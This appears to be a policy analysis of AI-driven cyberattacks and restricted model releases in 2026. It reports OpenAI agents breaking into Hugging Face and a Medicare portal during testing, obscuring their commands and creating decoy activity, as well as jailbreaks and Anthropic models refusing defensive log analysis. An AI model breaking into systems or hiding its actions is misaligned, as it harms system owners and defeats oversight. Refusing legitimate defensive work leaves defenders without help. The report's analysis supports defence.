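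Hugging Face's own evidence had not been enough to identify the attacker. In its first disclosure, the company wrote that it didn't know whether the agent used a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight model without restrictions. There were no people behind the attack, although the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believed it had been caught before they became involved. If someone had been running a downloaded model, nobody else would have had the records that solved the case.

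OpenAI named two of the models: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work. For the test, OpenAI had weakened their refusals and left off its public filters. The attack did not involve open weights, but it gives some idea of what could happen once people can download a model this capable and remove its refusals.

The Hugging Face incident is also a useful check on the tests with simulated networks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, yet it took part in a successful attack on a real company. The research model may have done the difficult parts, or Hugging Face may have been easier to enter because it has to process files from strangers. In either case, failing a hard range doesn't mean that a model is harmless to real companies.

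Nobody is sure who is legally responsible for such an attack. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the main US computer crime law. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet and led to its creator's conviction. Charging OpenAI would be difficult because the law mainly covers intentional access, and the company didn't tell its models to enter Hugging Face's systems. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation.

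### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The agent had left far more evidence than Hugging Face's staff could quickly read, so they wanted AI agents to analyse it. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Delangue told Fortune that a company also can't risk having its account flagged in the middle of an attack.

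Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The model helped them put the events in order, distinguish real damage from activity meant to mislead them, and list the credentials the agent had touched so they knew which to replace. The agent had encrypted many of its commands and split them into pieces, and GLM-5.2 helped decode most of them. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

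GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at building exploits, but this didn't matter much for reading logs. Special access to a closed model would have stopped the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the logs to another company during a break-in.

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack, which should mean fewer refusals next time. But if Hugging Face had used an OpenAI service for the original analysis, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it, and neither company would have known.

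David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, cited the case as a reason not to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face, however, wrote in its disclosure that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It recommended that, before an attack, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves.

That is sensible advice, although Hugging Face benefits commercially when people use open-weight models. Most organisations would also find it harder to follow than Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models and which already had the staff and machines.

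### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, which involved financial, medical and government data. It classed two as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

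The best-documented government case is in Australia, where parliament released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from them. Somebody had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

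| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email during a daily check |
| September 15 | The staff confirm that the flaw is real |
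| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national security officials learn of the breach |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces it |

The agency received no warning for 83 days, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least the last 29 of them. The government then took another nine days to tell its senior officials. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the break-in to July 18, based on the prime minister's announcement. The June date is probably right, because it comes from more detailed records released later.

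The agent had found a way to send commands to the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI's email, it read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, taken credentials, or set up a way to return.

The government also reported that the agent had accessed no personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. He compared the portal's security to a fence that wasn't very high. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

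Australia had to rely heavily on OpenAI's account because its own agencies hadn't noticed the break-in. Officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing, 12 days after its email. An inquiry is looking into why the agencies missed the break-in and whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI.

The model was closed, so open weights had no role in this breach either. Open weights could make a similar breach harder to discover, because OpenAI found the Medicare case by searching its own records, and the developer of a downloaded model wouldn't have such records.

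Filters for harmful requests probably wouldn't have prevented the breach, because asking for research on medical spending isn't suspicious. Tighter permissions would have been more useful, such as a rule that the agent could read web pages but not send commands to the servers behind them.

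## Restricted release and the time it gives defenders

A developer can give defenders access to a model that is good at hacking before publishing it or selling it to everyone. The defenders find and fix flaws in their software, and the developer then widens access. The toy model of lag and patching suggests that this helps only if fixes reach users quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu all tried versions of this approach in 2026, so some real figures are now available.

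### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), participants could together receive up to $100 million in free use of the model, and open-source security groups received $4 million in donations.

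The flaws the model found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. The FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Major browsers are among the programs people have searched most thoroughly for flaws, so defenders are unlikely to run out of them while models keep improving.

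By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

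Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports a total of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October. This total may not be comparable with the May figure, which left out less serious flaws.

### From a finding to an installed fix

Outsiders can't check most of what the partners found in their own software. More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Six outside security firms try to reproduce those findings and judge how serious they are. Anthropic publishes the running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

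| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Not counted |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, though "confirmed" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, so checking was the first bottleneck. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for it.

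Maintainers were the second bottleneck. Many are volunteers, and they were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. In May, several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

At that point, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw. But by November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of all the reported flaws. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second includes minor flaws and thousands of newer reports, but the backlog had clearly grown.

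The number of fixed flaws rose from 421 in late August to 629 on November 2, or about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need four years to fix the other 4,458. The true pace may be somewhat faster, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic can miss those fixes.

Companies can patch their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 was a public model and weaker than Mythos Preview. Having staff who could approve and release fixes seems to have mattered more than having the best model, although many of these flaws may have been minor.

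Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questions how serious the open-source flaws are. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Of the published flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms were less sceptical in May, when they agreed with 62% of Claude's high and critical ratings. If the same share applied to the 10,000 flaws announced that month, about 6,200 would be serious.

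Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) later explained that some other totals fell in November because many reports were duplicates. Some overworked maintainers had therefore received reports of the same flaw more than once.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding on the ledger, so outsiders can later verify that nobody has changed the record. The fingerprints will help settle individual cases, but they can't show whether the thousands of unreviewed findings are real.

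Even the 629 fixes may not protect many people yet. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, but users still have to install it. The victims of the React2Keys campaign had gone almost a year without installing the fix they needed. If defenders' head start ends soon after a large batch of fixes is released, attackers can still have many N-days to exploit.

### What vetted defenders must show, and who is left out

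OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. In August 2026 it had two tiers, according to Morris in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Blue provides a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Red adds specialised models for riskier research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which helps with exploit development.

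The requirements depend on who is applying. *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, by jakubfras, an admitted user, describes how individuals can verify their identity, while organisations apply for access for an approved group of staff. Security vendors submit a proposal, which OpenAI reviews before helping them build and test a product.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants must show who they are and what work they do, according to Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026). LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that they also accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. Identity checks make misuse easier to trace and banned users less likely to return under another name, but they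 can't reveal what someone intends to do.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 participants at the time, which is at most roughly one in a thousand of those who will need the tools. Everyone else faced broad restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, including legitimate work.

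The companies also profit from deciding who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with access may be able to sell a product that its competitors can't match. A volunteer or a small hospital has much less to offer in return and may not have anyone to handle the application.

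Developers can help defenders by sharing a model's results without giving them the model. Since August, Claude Security has been able to scan a company's own code with Claude Mythos 5. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes a $35 million fund of credits for groups that secure open-source software. In October, Anthropic began offering free regular scans to open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026).

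This is probably the best compromise for finding flaws, because it helps many defenders while giving attackers little. It wouldn't have helped Hugging Face during its break-in, when staff needed a model that would read live attack data. More scans could add to the backlog of unfixed flaws if nobody pays to fix them.

OpenAI has put some money into that part of the problem. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it runs Patch the Planet, an effort to help open-source projects turn findings into fixes. More than 30 projects had signed up, including Python and the data-transfer tool cURL, according to ITPro. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders who have few resources. The number of installed fixes would be a better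 measure of Daybreak's results than these figures, which measure effort.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model first. According to eWeek, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, which has worked with Zhipu on safety, told Reuters that Zhipu was the first Chinese developer he knew of to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds.

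The delay applied only to the full model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists GLM-5.3 as available through Zhipu's paid service at launch, with subscriptions from $18 a month. Zhipu could still monitor paying customers and ban them. But it published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, the model used in the $20.40 attack on Chrome, while it was still withholding the full model's weights.

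Some partners had a head start of more than two weeks. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and several security firms in China, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, that had tested the model before the announcement. They had confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

Zhipu had published the details of only 53 of these flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Some of those may already have had fixes. For the rest, two weeks was about as long as maintainers needed to write a patch for one serious flaw, which left users no time to install it. In the toy model, if patching takes three months on average, a two-week delay leaves 86% of the flaws unpatched.

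The two weeks were more useful for strengthening the model's safeguards, although these turned out to be easy to bypass. Zhipu also launched a scanning service called OpenVuln, and Axios reports that it offered scans to open-source maintainers. Now that the weights are public, defenders can keep using GLM-5.3 for this work without anyone's approval. The head of the web-hosting company Vercel, whose engineers had tested the model, expected its low cost to be "a boon for defensive security work", according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

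### Government limits on release

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign nationals from other users, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak that involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic saw revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If that account is right, the order did very little to hinder attackers while depriving defenders of a useful tool.

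The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the order. Older Anthropic models had stayed available, so defenders could continue some of their work.

Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, according to CAISI (2026), while Fable 5 was offline. The US government could order an American company to turn off its service, but it had no similar power over a Chinese company's weights once people around the world had copied them.

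Lawfare calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on improving security. A government can still delay access to a model that has no open-weight equal yet. But the June order also stopped vetted defenders from using Mythos 5, so it wasn't designed to give them a head start.

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers instead of ruling on each release. Under Article 55, a developer whose general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It excuses developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic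 risk.

These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including Chinese companies. They don't require companies to give defenders a head start, although thorough testing would take time and could provide one. The duty to protect a model against theft has little effect once its developer has published the weights, so most of what the Act can then achieve for that model depends on what the developer did before release.

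### Whether the head start was long enough

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Zhipu published a model with a similar score for building exploits, and Fasano and colleagues say such models "have now arrived". Glasswing's first partners therefore had a head start of just under five months over people using downloaded weights, which fits the usual lag of four to seven months.

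In the toy model, an average patching time of three months leaves about a fifth of the flaws open after five months. The open-source figures are much worse. Three fixes a day would close roughly 2% of the about 4,500 open flaws each month, leaving 90% open after five months. Large companies that fix their own products probably did far better, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

People without access to Mythos Preview still benefited when those companies shipped their fixes. A hospital that runs Windows, for example, doesn't have to scan Windows itself. But it couldn't use the model to check its own software and network settings, which no Glasswing partner was likely to examine for it. Exclusion therefore most hurt organisations with a lot of custom software and few security staff. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that the project hadn't yet reduced the risk enough.

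Whether a delay was long enough depends on which flaws were fixed, not just on how many, because attackers can use only the flaws that their own model can find and exploit. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws, and the first comparable open-weight model can exploit 60 of them. If nearly all users have installed fixes for those 60, the delay was long enough for that batch, even if the other 940 are still open. If maintainers have fixed 900 flaws but none of the 60, the delay was far too short. A stronger open-weight model could later exploit more of the 1,000, so somebody would have to check again with each major release.

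Anthropic could run this test now. It has a private list of confirmed flaws, and it could give GLM-5.3 the affected software without revealing where the flaws are. Anthropic would then need to know how many users had installed each fix. A company such as Microsoft can count many of these installations through its update service, but a volunteer who publishes source code often doesn't know who is using it.

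## Attacks and vulnerabilities after capable weights were released

According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25, 2026, three days before its own deadline. Anyone could then download a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. If downloadable weights make attacks more common, the increase should start to appear in data from after that date.

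### What people forecast in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects this forecast and two others from the same week. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the model would give attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all software, and the result "would be chaos". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it.

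According to humanxai (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected open-weight models to take about six months to catch up at finding bugs. He expected that every ransomware group would then be able to find and exploit flaws without leaving traces for the police.

Wiblin and Mowshowitz described what would happen if attackers had Mythos Preview itself. GLM-5.3 came out more than four months later, after defenders had used closed models to fix some of the flaws, and it is still weak at long attacks. If attacks do little damage in the autumn, that would therefore not prove that a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have been harmless.

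Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought these forecasts were exaggerated. Even so, the Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treated the danger from a downloadable Mythos as more tangible than earlier worries about open-weight models, such as biological risks.

Just over a month after the GLM-5.3 release, Lambert went further, arguing that the model had reached the feared level of ability and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He also said his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction, that open-weight models would do unprecedented harm by crippling computer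 infrastructure.

A month was too short to show whether the forecasts were right. Attackers need time to build tools around a new model, and victims need time to notice a break-in and report it, so evidence would probably have been scarce in early autumn even if the forecasts were right.

### Black October

"Black October" is the security industry's name for a run of critical disclosures and large thefts that began a few weeks later. The best known was the disclosure of PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let attackers run code on web servers that use PHP. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) cites an estimate that PHP2Shell affected more than 70% of the internet. Some European governments took their websites offline on October 21, the day the fix came out. In the same week, GitLab, which makes software for storing and managing code, fixed a flaw that could let an outsider run code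 without logging in. The flaw affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). On October 29, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

PHP2Shell is poor evidence against open weights, because defenders found it with closed models. Silcock explains that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, discovered the flaws separately, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers did not fix it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

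The PHP Foundation says that Calif then leaked a video of the exploit and that another company, Chainguard, published fixes six hours early. By the time the official fix came out, attackers were already exploiting the flaws. They may have used either downloaded or closed models to turn the leaks into exploits.

On October 30, Lambert returned to his argument and largely stood by it, but admitted he was nervous. He now thought "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry works with software. He also thought some of the AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability deserved more credit. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. The Binance theft didn't change his mind, because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being hacked.

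### Published vulnerabilities

A published vulnerability normally gets a CVE number, its identifier in a public international catalogue. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 new CVEs for 2026, but the total passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). That month experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that one tracker had counted 97,664 by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

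The monthly figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Those for January and August come from Google, as reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). The last row is KIberblick's November total minus the 57,883 that Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, gives for the first eight months.

| Period in 2026 | New CVEs per month |
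|---|---|
| January | 5,045 |
| August | 10,740 |
| September 1 to November 13 | About 16,000 on average |

The number of CVEs disclosed grew by about 11% a month between January and August. If that growth had continued, roughly 31,700 would have been disclosed between the release and mid-November. The actual number was about 39,800, or about 25% above the earlier trend, though part of the gap may come from combining different trackers.

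The 25% rise is in disclosed vulnerabilities, not attacks. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase, and that much of this searching is defensive. Anthropic's own programme contributed little, with 442 CVEs by November 9. According to Zero Day Clock, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count even if nobody finds more flaws.

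Many of the flaws are also of little use to attackers, which is why Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, calls the number of fixes in an update misleading. Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws before the fixes appeared. These counts of exploited flaws leave out attacks that began afterwards, when a model that can find a flaw by analyzing its patch is most useful.

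### Flaws that attackers exploited

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted the additions to that list. Cisco's threat research unit, Talos, made a similar comparison in October, and Google and VulnCheck keep their own records.

| Measure | Latest figure | Baseline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
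| Additions to CISA's list | 324 in 2026, by November 27 | 224 in 2025 | KBY Technologies |
| Growth of additions to CISA's list | 37%, in October | A year earlier | Hinton |
| Exploited flaws counted by Google | 141 from January to August | 127 in all of 2025 | Greig |
| Share of published flaws that attackers exploit | About 1.4%, in November | Roughly unchanged | KIberblick |

Google's count is the most useful for judging what was happening before GLM-5.3's weights were released, because only its last week falls after the release. Attackers were already exploiting new flaws at a monthly rate 67% higher than in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's growth figure as almost 100%, probably from a different comparison. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly turning published fixes into exploits,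 not to a surge in zero-days.

The number of published flaws has doubled. If the share that are exploited has stayed at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from roughly 670 to 1,400, which is a much larger increase than CISA's list shows.

CISA's list may be too short. In November, attackers exploited flaws in OpenEMR, a free health-records system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, and none of these flaws was on the list by early December. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy systems that VulnCheck set up in seven countries. Attacks on five of the flaws began within 24 hours after those flaws received CVE numbers. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, all from 12 internet addresses, so there may have been few attackers.

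Attackers were already fast before the release. In February, one group was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Hackers exploited a GitLab flaw "shortly after" its disclosure in August, before the release (Arghire, 2026, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*), and a second flaw one day after its disclosure in September, after the release (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). These cases don't show any clear change at the end of August.

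Broader data doesn't settle the question either. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), but more than half of that quarter came before the release.

Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the exploited flaws detected on their systems, and that fixes were taking longer. Slow and incomplete fixes help an attacker with any capable model.

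### Incident responders' workload

Victims often keep break-ins secret, so the companies they call for help have some of the best data on how often they happen. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases in October, many between 30% and 100%.

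| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change in incidents | October 2025 |

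On October 29 alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. But counts of requests for help can overstate the number of break-ins, because a victim that one firm rejects will call another. Frightened companies may also ask for an investigation when nobody has broken in. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) lists false alarms among the things exhausting responders. Counts of completed work, by contrast, can understate the number of break-ins, because a firm with no spare staff can't take on more incidents.

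The flat results make a uniform surge unlikely. Rapid7 also said that minor intrusions were rising sharply but severe ones had stayed level. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so the average incident apparently took more work.

The survey doesn't separate ransomware from other incidents, but one case in it suggests that ransomware gangs are now limited by how many victims their members can extort at once. When an American company tried to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait. A model may have helped the gang break into more networks than its members could handle.

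### Intrusions reported in November and December

Several campaigns that came to light in these months affected many organisations at once. CrowdStrike, a security company, documented activity that targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). The React2Keys campaign took secrets from over 400. In November, the FBI also issued its alert about ARTEX attacks on government and other sectors, and Google published its account of the largely automated operation against French websites.

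These numbers mix targets with breaches, so they can't be added together. The dates also complicate the comparison, because attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, possibly before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and React2Keys relied on a flaw that React's developers had disclosed in December 2025.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Attacks have probably increased since August, but several other things changed at about the same time as the release, including defenders' own searches for flaws. Each flaw defenders publish gives attackers another N-day, so better models for defenders can increase exploitation even if attackers' tools stay the same. In the OpenEMR case, VulnCheck had published many of the flaws that attackers then used against its decoys.

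Closed models also improved, including with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Criminals can use closed models through stolen keys or accounts bought from middlemen. Experts Reuters consulted blamed freely available agent tools for making hackers more effective, but these tools can often run on either open-weight or closed models.

Some of the growth continued an earlier trend. Rapid7 described its 41% increase as part of "a year-long climb". If its incidents grew at a steady rate over those 12 months, they had already risen by about 33% when Zhipu released the weights, and rose only about 6% more in the next two months.

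On the other hand, attackers take time to adopt new tools, so most of the effect could still be to come. In June, Lawfare noted that vulnerability researchers were getting better at using open-weight models to find bugs, and criminals presumably have to learn too. In the first week of September, honeypots tracked by Zero Day Clock were still recording attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018, which attackers can scan for without GLM-5.3.

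Investigators seldom know which model an attacker used, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can turn public fixes into working attacks, but a victim's logs would look much the same if a closed model had written the exploit. Counting incidents more carefully therefore won't identify the model. Investigators would need evidence from attackers' own machines, covering the months before and after August, to show whether attackers switched to downloaded models and whether switching helped them.

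### Which forecasts have held up

Anthropic was right that the abilities would spread quickly. Stamos estimated six months, but GLM-5.3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, took less than five. Stamos's prediction about ransomware has less support. If every gang could now find and exploit new flaws, Rapid7 would probably have seen severe incidents rise too.

Mowshowitz's word "chaos" fairly describes October for some responders. Lambert replied that the chaos had so far affected only organisations running large digital products. That was a reasonable description of the disclosures, but hospitals and clinics running OpenEMR also had to deal with more than 100 new CVEs in November. Wiblin's "disaster" hasn't happened on the scale the word suggests, although GLM-5.3 is an imperfect substitute for Mythos Preview.

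Lambert's prediction of an acceleration fits most of the data better than a sudden jump, because exploitation was already rising and several firms saw increases of less than 100%. His claim that little had changed held true for only a few weeks. He has also not shown that the world would have coped with an open-weight Mythos in April, when Mozilla had not yet shipped the 271 Firefox fixes it made with that model's help.
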